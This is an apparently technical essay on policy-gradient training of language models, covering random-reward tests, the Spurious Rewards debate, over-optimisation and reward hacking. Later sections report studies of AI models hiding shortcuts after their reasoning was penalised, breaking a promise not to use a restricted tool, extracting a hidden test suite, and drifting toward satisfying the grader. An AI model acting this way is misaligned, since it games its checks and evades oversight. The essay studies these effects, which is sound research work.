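Because every response here has the same length, dividing by length only rescales the gradient. If C can end the response, lengths are one or two, and the test also covers the mask and the length divisor. The toy model doesn't test for rounding differences between the full-size sampler and trainer, or cover what the optimiser does with the gradient.

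### What coin flips can detect

The random-reward test uses the real model and replaces the grader with a coin flip, so each response earns 1 or 0 with equal chance. Every policy then has an expected reward of 0.5 and there is nothing to learn. The advantage $A$ is independent of the response, so with on-policy data

$$\mathbb{E}[A\,s]=\mathbb{E}[A]\;\mathbb{E}[s]=0$$

Coin-flip rewards, unlike a constant reward, still give nonzero advantages after the trainer subtracts the group mean. The trainer therefore updates the model at every step, but in no consistent direction.

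Subtracting the group mean also makes the test miss many faults, such as top-p sampling, a wrong temperature and division by length. The average advantage becomes zero, so the product above is zero even if the average score is not. The test then mainly detects operations that treat positive and negative advantages differently, such as PPO's clip. A developer can detect a mismatch between sampler and trainer by leaving out the baseline, because the average reward of 0.5 then produces the drift described earlier for constant rewards.

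A consistent change across runs doesn't prove that the gradient is biased, because finite steps can also cause one. Chen and colleagues derive the average effect of one unclipped step on entropy, using an idealised softmax update with random rewards:

$$\mathbb{E}[H_{\text{new}}-H_{\text{old}}]\approx-\frac{1-2^{1-G}}{G}\,\Phi(\pi)\,\eta^2$$

For two tokens with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, $\Phi=1+(1-2p)\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Entropy falls on average when $p$ is between 0.176 and 0.824, and rises outside that range. The effect per step is proportional to the square of the step size $\eta$, whereas the effect of a biased gradient is proportional to $\eta$. Halving $\eta$ and doubling the number of steps therefore roughly halves the total effect of finite steps but leaves the total effect of a fixed bias unchanged. Clipping needs a separate comparison because smaller steps also trigger it less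 often.

| Run | What a consistent change would suggest |
|---|---|
| Every reward is 0 | weight decay, a KL penalty or another term is moving the model |
| Coin flips without clipping | finite steps, or a fault other than clipping |
| Coin flips with clipping | clipping, if the unclipped runs show no such change |
| Coin flips, half the learning rate, twice the steps | a biased gradient if the change persists, finite steps if it halves |

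Each of the coin-flip rows needs several runs with different random seeds. If final accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the average is 5 points for four runs and 2.5 points for 16. Random movement can also raise the average score even though the average parameter change is zero, because accuracy is a curved function of the parameters. This can happen if the starting model does unusually badly on the benchmark compared with models that have similar parameters.

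### A gain of 21 points

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, drew wide attention to random rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO and no KL penalty for 300 steps. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, began at 49.4%. These were the gains from different rewards:

| Response earns 1 if | Gain in points |
|---|---|
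| its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| its answer matches the original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| its answer matches a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a coin flip succeeds | 21.4 |
| it puts something in an answer box | 13.8 |

The gain from random rewards depended heavily on the model. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved later and less. Every reward except the random one clearly helped the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models. Llama and OLMo models barely improved or got worse with random rewards. When every reward was 0, training changed nothing, as it should.

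Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to what they call code reasoning, in which the model writes Python as part of its solution but cannot run it. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers. It was right in 60.9% of those and 28.0% of the rest. Random-reward training raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift would have raised overall accuracy by about 10 points, roughly half the gain.

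An experiment without training supports this account. Making the model begin each answer with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy by 15.0 points. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points, so strengthening this behavior would not help every model.

### The case for clipping

If the rewards carry no information, something else must make the habit more common, and Shao and colleagues proposed that it is clipping. They show that, with random rewards, the clipped gradient averages zero for tokens inside the clipping range. If a token's probability has moved outside the range since sampling, the average gradient pushes it back toward the range.

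This affects rare and common tokens differently. Suppose a policy chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and an earlier update from the same batch has moved the rare token's logit up or down by 0.21, with equal chance. The rare token's probability is then either 21% higher or 17% lower, so with $\epsilon=0.2$ only the rise leaves the clipping range. After a rise, the clip removes the gradient from positive advantages and keeps the one from negative advantages. After a fall, it removes nothing. With advantages of 1 and −1, the average update to the rare token's logit is −0.027. The common token can't exceed the upper limit, because its probability would have to be above 1.08. Probability therefore tends to move toward tokens the model already prefers.

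Shao and colleagues tested this by removing the effect of clipping in three ways. One was to delete the clip from the code. The other two cut the standard eight updates per batch to one, by using either more samples per update or smaller batches, which kept every probability ratio at 1. Runs with clipping improved consistently across seeds, but runs without it did not improve on average.

The experiment shows that clipping made improvement more reliable in this setup, but not that improvement requires clipping. The single-update runs were stable, but they took only an eighth as many updates, so they had less opportunity to change. The runs without the clip took the same number of updates as the clipped runs, but their results varied widely and some reached high accuracy. The 2025 version left the exact mechanism to future work. In the February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues present clipping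 bias as the explanation and add that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

### Algorithms that stay flat

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used random rewards to compare algorithms on the same 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy stayed flat with random rewards and improved with true ones under both RLOO and REBEL, which fits differences in log-probability to differences in reward. With random rewards, PPO and GRPO could change accuracy considerably in either direction, and GRPO improved the model with one seed and made it worse with another.

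Opposite results from two seeds show that GRPO moved the model further, but not that it has a consistent bias. The team's bandit experiment is better evidence of such a bias. When two actions were equally good, GRPO favoured whichever was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE showed no such preference.

Oertell and colleagues blame both clipping and normalisation. But when the rewards are coin flips, dividing by their standard deviation can't bias the average gradient, because the divisor depends only on the flips. It can make the steps larger, which lets the model drift further. Chen and colleagues also point out that Oertell's team used a fifth of Shao's learning rate, a smaller batch, different training problems and a limit of 1,024 tokens per response. The two sets of language-model results therefore aren't directly comparable.

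### Poor baselines and leaked test problems

According to Chen and colleagues, Oertell's team also argues that evaluation artefacts explain the gains. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu develop that argument in a separate critique, starting with the random-reward study. They argue that papers often test the starting model with an unfavourable prompt, so training appears to add ability when it only makes up for the prompt. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong replied that a better evaluation might raise the scores before and after training by the same amount. Settling this requires testing the model before and after training with the same improved setup.

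Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found evidence of such a problem. The official chat template, a fixed text format placed around each question, sharply lowered the starting accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Much of the apparent gain from training only restored the accuracy the model had without the template.

They also found that Qwen had probably already seen the MATH-500 problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, and it answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems correctly. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen's figures were 0% and 2%.

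To avoid leaked problems, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions and trained the same model on them. True rewards steadily improved the model until it beat the best of 16 attempts by the original. Random rewards gave unstable results and no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly ruined the model's accuracy. Similarly, in Shao's experiments, random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but the gains from spurious rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, whose problems were written after the models' training data ended.

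Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards help the model retrieve memorised answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that, during such training, a contaminated model gets better at predicting the answer tokens but worse at predicting the prompt. This evidence makes MATH-500 a poor test for Qwen models, but it doesn't prove that memory caused the whole gain, because arithmetic expressions also differ from word problems in style and in how much a model can change its method for solving them. The contamination and clipping explanations are also compatible, since Wu and colleagues use clipping to explain why the memorised answers become more likely.

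### Gains without clipping

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Shao's settings, except that their prompt told the model to put its final answer in a box. They found nearly the opposite pattern, in which accuracy could fall with clipping and often rose without it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. It still lowered entropy, which rose without clipping, but accuracy could improve in both cases.

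These repeated runs are good evidence that the improvement doesn't need clipping. The paper's theoretical argument is less convincing. It relies on a calculation that the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the clipping correction. But with random rewards the unclipped part is noise that averages to zero, while the correction can have a consistent direction. Over $n$ independent updates, noise grows with $\sqrt n$ and a consistent correction grows with $n$, so a correction 17 times smaller could match the noise after about 300 updates. Shao's runs took 2,400 updates, eight in each of 300 steps.

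Chen and colleagues also report gains in other model families. A version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps without clipping, before its gradients exploded around step 150. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, improved early in training on AIME problems, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains. Contamination could still explain the Llama result, because the paper describes that model's base and teacher as contaminated on MATH-500. The Llama model and QwQ-32B were also limited to 8,192 tokens per response, so learning to finish sooner could have contributed to their gains.

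To explain why stronger models benefit, Chen and colleagues calculate how much advantage correct responses lose when coin flips replace true rewards. In a group of $G$ responses with $n$ correct, the average loss is $n(G-n)/G$. With 16 responses, this is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But the loss equals the total advantage that correct responses would have had under true rewards, so their average advantage under coin flips is zero. The calculation helps explain why stronger models have steadier training curves, but not why their average accuracy should rise.

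*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic word problems, whose answers the model could not have memorised. The study trained checkpoints saved during the development of OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-parameter model. One checkpoint, from just after the developers switched to more selective training data, gained 26.8 points on average. From a start of 13.5%, four of its eight runs reached 59.0% to 77.5%, and the other four averaged no more than 22%. Across twelve checkpoints from this stage, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three.

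In another experiment, the team gave two checkpoints identical responses and identical coin flips. Over 16 runs with the later checkpoint's responses, the later checkpoint gained 13.7 points and the earlier one gained 2.9. Because both trained on the same responses, the gap must come from the models. The prompt also mattered. When Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%.

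The cause of the original 21-point gain is still unsettled. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, notes that the competing studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Each explanation has support in some setting, and several could apply to the same run.

### Attributing a gain to the reward

Mao and colleagues prove that coin-flip rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, yet a model trained on them can gain 20 points on a standard test. A similar gain after training with true rewards could therefore have the same causes. Even a rising training reward doesn't rule this out, because a model that drifts toward a better habit for any reason will get higher rewards from an accurate grader.

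A true-reward run should be compared with a random-reward run that uses the same model, prompt, number of updates and range of seeds. The version of *Spurious Rewards* presented at ICML 2026 recommends such runs as diagnostic controls. True rewards raised the MATH-500 score by 29.1 points, but this was only 7.7 points more than random rewards did. That difference is a rough measure of what the model learned from the reward, because the effects of the reward's information and of the rest of training need not be additive. Code reasoning became more common and stayed so with random rewards, whereas with true rewards it later declined as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language.

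## An accurate gradient of a flawed reward

A trainer can pass every check on its gradient and still teach the wrong thing, because the gradient is that of the reward as coded. The developer usually wants something the code only approximates, such as useful answers or working software. Let the measured reward be the intended reward $r^*$ plus an error $e$ that may depend on the response. The gradient for a prompt then splits in the same way:

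$$\mathbb{E}[r\,s]=\mathbb{E}[r^*s]+\mathbb{E}[e\,s]$$

A flawed reward can be written as the intended reward plus an error, so its policy gradient is the sum of a gradient from each. REINFORCE gives an unbiased estimate of this sum, which means its average update includes the error's gradient as well as the intended one. Larger batches and better baselines make the estimate of both more precise.

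A constant error cancels on average, so the harm comes from errors that differ between responses. Suppose the model gives either a careful answer or a confident one, and a single logit controls the probability of the confident one, now 0.2. The grader overrates the confident answer:

| Reward | Careful answer | Confident answer | Gradient for the confident answer's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.032 |
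| Error | 0 | 0.3 | +0.048 |
| Measured | 0.7 | 0.8 | +0.016 |

Training makes the confident answer more common. The average measured reward rises from 0.72 toward 0.8, while the average intended reward falls from 0.66 toward 0.5.

Training on a flawed reward can still improve the intended reward. If $g^*$ is the gradient of the intended reward and $g_e$ is the gradient of the reward error, a small step along their sum changes the intended reward at a rate of $\|g^*\|^2+g^*\!\cdot g_e$. This rate is positive unless $g_e$ has a component opposite $g^*$ that is at least as large as $g^*$ itself. The sign can change as the policy changes. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a theorem that two reward functions are unhackable over all stochastic policies only if one of them is constant. "Unhackable" means that no change of policy raises one and lowers the other. (Two rewards that rank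 every policy identically are an exception.) The theorem shows that a harmful policy change exists for almost any imperfect reward, but not that training will find it.

### Noise is a different problem

If random grading noise averages to zero for every response, it adds variance to the gradient estimate without biasing it. Dividing by the group's standard deviation complicates this slightly, because noise inflates the standard deviation and so changes how much weight each prompt gets.

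Taking more samples reduces noise but not systematic error. Suppose each grade in the example above also has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The gradient estimate from one response then has a standard deviation of about 0.2. With 100 responses, noise makes the update go in the intended direction about 21% of the time. With 10,000, this practically never happens, because the estimate stays close to +0.016.

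Some mistakes that don't average to zero are also fairly harmless. If a checker passes each wrong answer with probability $a$ and fails each right one with probability $b$, the average grade is $a+(1-a-b)\,r^*$, where $r^*$ is the correct grade of 1 or 0. The constant $a$ doesn't affect the expected gradient, and the factor $1-a-b$ only shrinks it, to 80% of its size when both rates are 10%. Mistakes do more harm when wrong answers of one kind pass more often than others, because the model can learn to produce that kind.

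### Over-optimisation

In practice the intended reward often rises before it falls. Three kinds of response are enough to reproduce this. Say the starting model gives a bad answer 89.9% of the time, a good one 10%, and an exploit, which is worthless but fools the grader, 0.1%. The measured rewards are 0, 1 and 1.5. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ gives:

| $\beta$ | Good answers | Exploits | Average measured reward |
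|---|---|---|---|
| starting model | 10% | 0.1% | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 1% | 0.46 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 10% | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 40% | 60% | 1.30 |
| 0.05 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 1.50 |

The measured reward improves in every row, so it gives no warning of the decline.

Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect with language models. Human labels are costly in the numbers such a study needs, so a "gold" reward model stood in for people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, optimised a policy against a proxy, and tracked the gold score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

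$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that depend on the proxy's size and training data (this $\beta$ is not the penalty strength). The curve peaks at $d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. By about 2.7 times that distance the whole gain is gone.

A gold model is only a stand-in for human judgment, but the same pattern appears with other training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, when GPT-4 judges the results. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the exact formula matters less than the rise and fall.

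*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far an imperfect proxy limits the true reward a developer can achieve, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It also covers the effect of the amount of preference data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no explicit law. It selects the best of several samples or reweights the policy's probabilities, as in the table above, so it measures the flaw in the reward without the complications of policy gradients.

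### Penalising the text or the conduct

Developers who notice an exploit may add a penalty for it, but the penalty is also a measured quantity. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run that accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, terms that signal open discussion of shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

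If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, the shortcuts the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while those it mentioned fell by only about a tenth. The 61% drop in language about shortcuts therefore greatly overstates how much the model's behavior improved. That language stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

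If the reward penalises mentioning a shortcut, following an accurate gradient can teach the model to take the shortcut silently. The penalty lowers the reward for open shortcuts but doesn't change how a silent shortcut compares with an honest solution. If the silent shortcut passes the tests more often, the rest of the reward still favours it. The developer also can no longer detect the problem by reading the model's written reasoning.

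### Siding with the grader

A model can exploit a grader without representing it. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives the example of a boat in a video game that spins in circles to collect points. This is reward hacking, meaning unintended behaviour that earns high reward. Reward-seeking means reasoning about what will earn reward and acting on it, which can produce good behaviour as long as the grader rewards it.

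In training, it is hard to tell whether a model is motivated to follow the developer's intentions or to satisfy the grader. Both motives lead to the same reward wherever the grader agrees with those intentions, so the gradient does not favour the intended motive. Where the grader errs, a model that tries to satisfy it gets more reward.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model follows its grader's preferences or its users' by changing what it had learned about them. They trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The difference in how often the two copies use a style shows whose preference the model follows. The documents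 give the grader and users opposite preferences because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users share it.

They applied the method to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose during training, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. Preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little.

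In another test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. It broke the promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

Before it saw any documents, the later checkpoint broke the promise at close to the 87% rate. The documents on honesty lowered the rate, so whether it kept the promise depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. At the earlier checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate, perhaps because both made honesty more prominent.

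The method also worked on models with known motives. Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. A version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to hack rewards shifted toward the grader by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. According to the companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a weaker reward hacker based on Kimi K2.5 shifted far less.

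The trend may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) could not reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. One student project is not conclusive, but the o3 evidence also comes from a single training run.

### Which traits spread

Reinforcement learning can make a trait more common even if the trait does nothing to earn reward. Let $\tau(y)$ be 1 if a response has the trait and 0 otherwise, and suppose an update multiplies each response's probability by $w(y)/\bar w$, where $\bar w$ is the average of $w$. The trait's frequency then changes by

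$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[\tau]=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,\tau)}{\bar w}$$

This is the selection term of the Price equation in evolutionary biology. Suppose 30% of responses discuss the grader, and 60% of those are correct, compared with 40% of the rest. If an update makes every correct response 10% more likely before rescaling, the share that discuss the grader rises from 30% to 30.4%, whether or not the discussion helped the model find the answer.

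The formula assumes a fixed list of responses, each with its own probability. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) first tested the Price equation under that assumption by training a small tabular policy with GRPO. Traits positively correlated with reward became more common and negatively correlated traits became less common, as the equation requires. The paper then tested small language models, where an update on one response can change the probabilities of many others because they share parameters.

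Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a related framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The team reports verifying it on several training pipelines and models. The framework also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, including reward-seeking. Verifying that the decomposition accounts for changes in a trait does not confirm this prediction.

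The plateau calculation for rare answers shows why the prediction is plausible. With exact gradients and a step size of 1, a strategy that starts with probability $p_0$ needs roughly $1/p_0$ updates to become common. Suppose each environment has its own shortcut with a starting probability of 0.01, and reward-seeking starts at 0.0001 but works in every environment. A shortcut needs about 100 updates in its own environment, while reward-seeking needs about 10,000 in total. With ten environments, the shortcuts become common first, after about 1,000 total updates. With 1,000 environments, they would need about 100,000, so reward-seeking becomes common first.

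In this calculation, the two are equal when the number of environments equals the ratio of the starting probabilities, here 100. This condition is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and *Physics of RL* finds a nearly straight boundary in its toy model. However, my calculation relies on strong assumptions.

Both strategies earn the same reward, and reward-seeking learned in one environment carries over fully to all the others. In a real model, reward-seeking may carry over only partly, which would delay it.

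### What limits the damage

A poor optimiser does not reliably protect against a grader's errors. Halving every gradient makes the policy follow nearly the same path at half the speed, so it slows useful learning as well. Bias is not selective either, since PPO's clip can slow the growth of a rare exploit but slows a rare correct solution in the same way. Even a rare exploit is likely to appear in a long run. With 512 responses per update, 300 updates draw about 154,000 responses, so an exploit with a probability of one in 10,000 would appear about 15 times even if training did not make it more likely. Gao and colleagues found a similar relationship between proxy and gold scores whether they used reinforcement learning or picked the best of several samples.

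Better rewards address the cause. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* summarises results in which larger proxy reward models led to higher gold scores. Developers can also collect new feedback on the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this slows over-optimisation, but the gains shrink with each round. Automatic checks have weaknesses too. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by the testing organisation METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test suite.

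A KL penalty limits how far the policy can move toward responses that the reward wrongly favours. In the example with three kinds of response, good answers outnumber exploits as long as $\beta$ is above about 0.11. A developer can't calculate that threshold without knowing the exploit's starting probability and how much the grader overrates it. A tight limit can also change what the model learns. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that models with a small KL budget relied more on simple features such as length, and that correcting for length did not reduce over-optimisation.

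Early stopping needs no change to the reward. Under the fitted curve, stopping at $k$ times the best distance keeps a fraction $k(1-\ln k)$ of the largest possible gain. Stopping at half the best distance keeps 85%, while stopping at twice the best distance keeps 61%, so it is better to stop somewhat too early than too late. Finding the peak requires a second measure of quality that training does not optimise, such as human review of fresh responses. If the developer repeatedly uses that measure to choose between runs, its errors start to influence the result.
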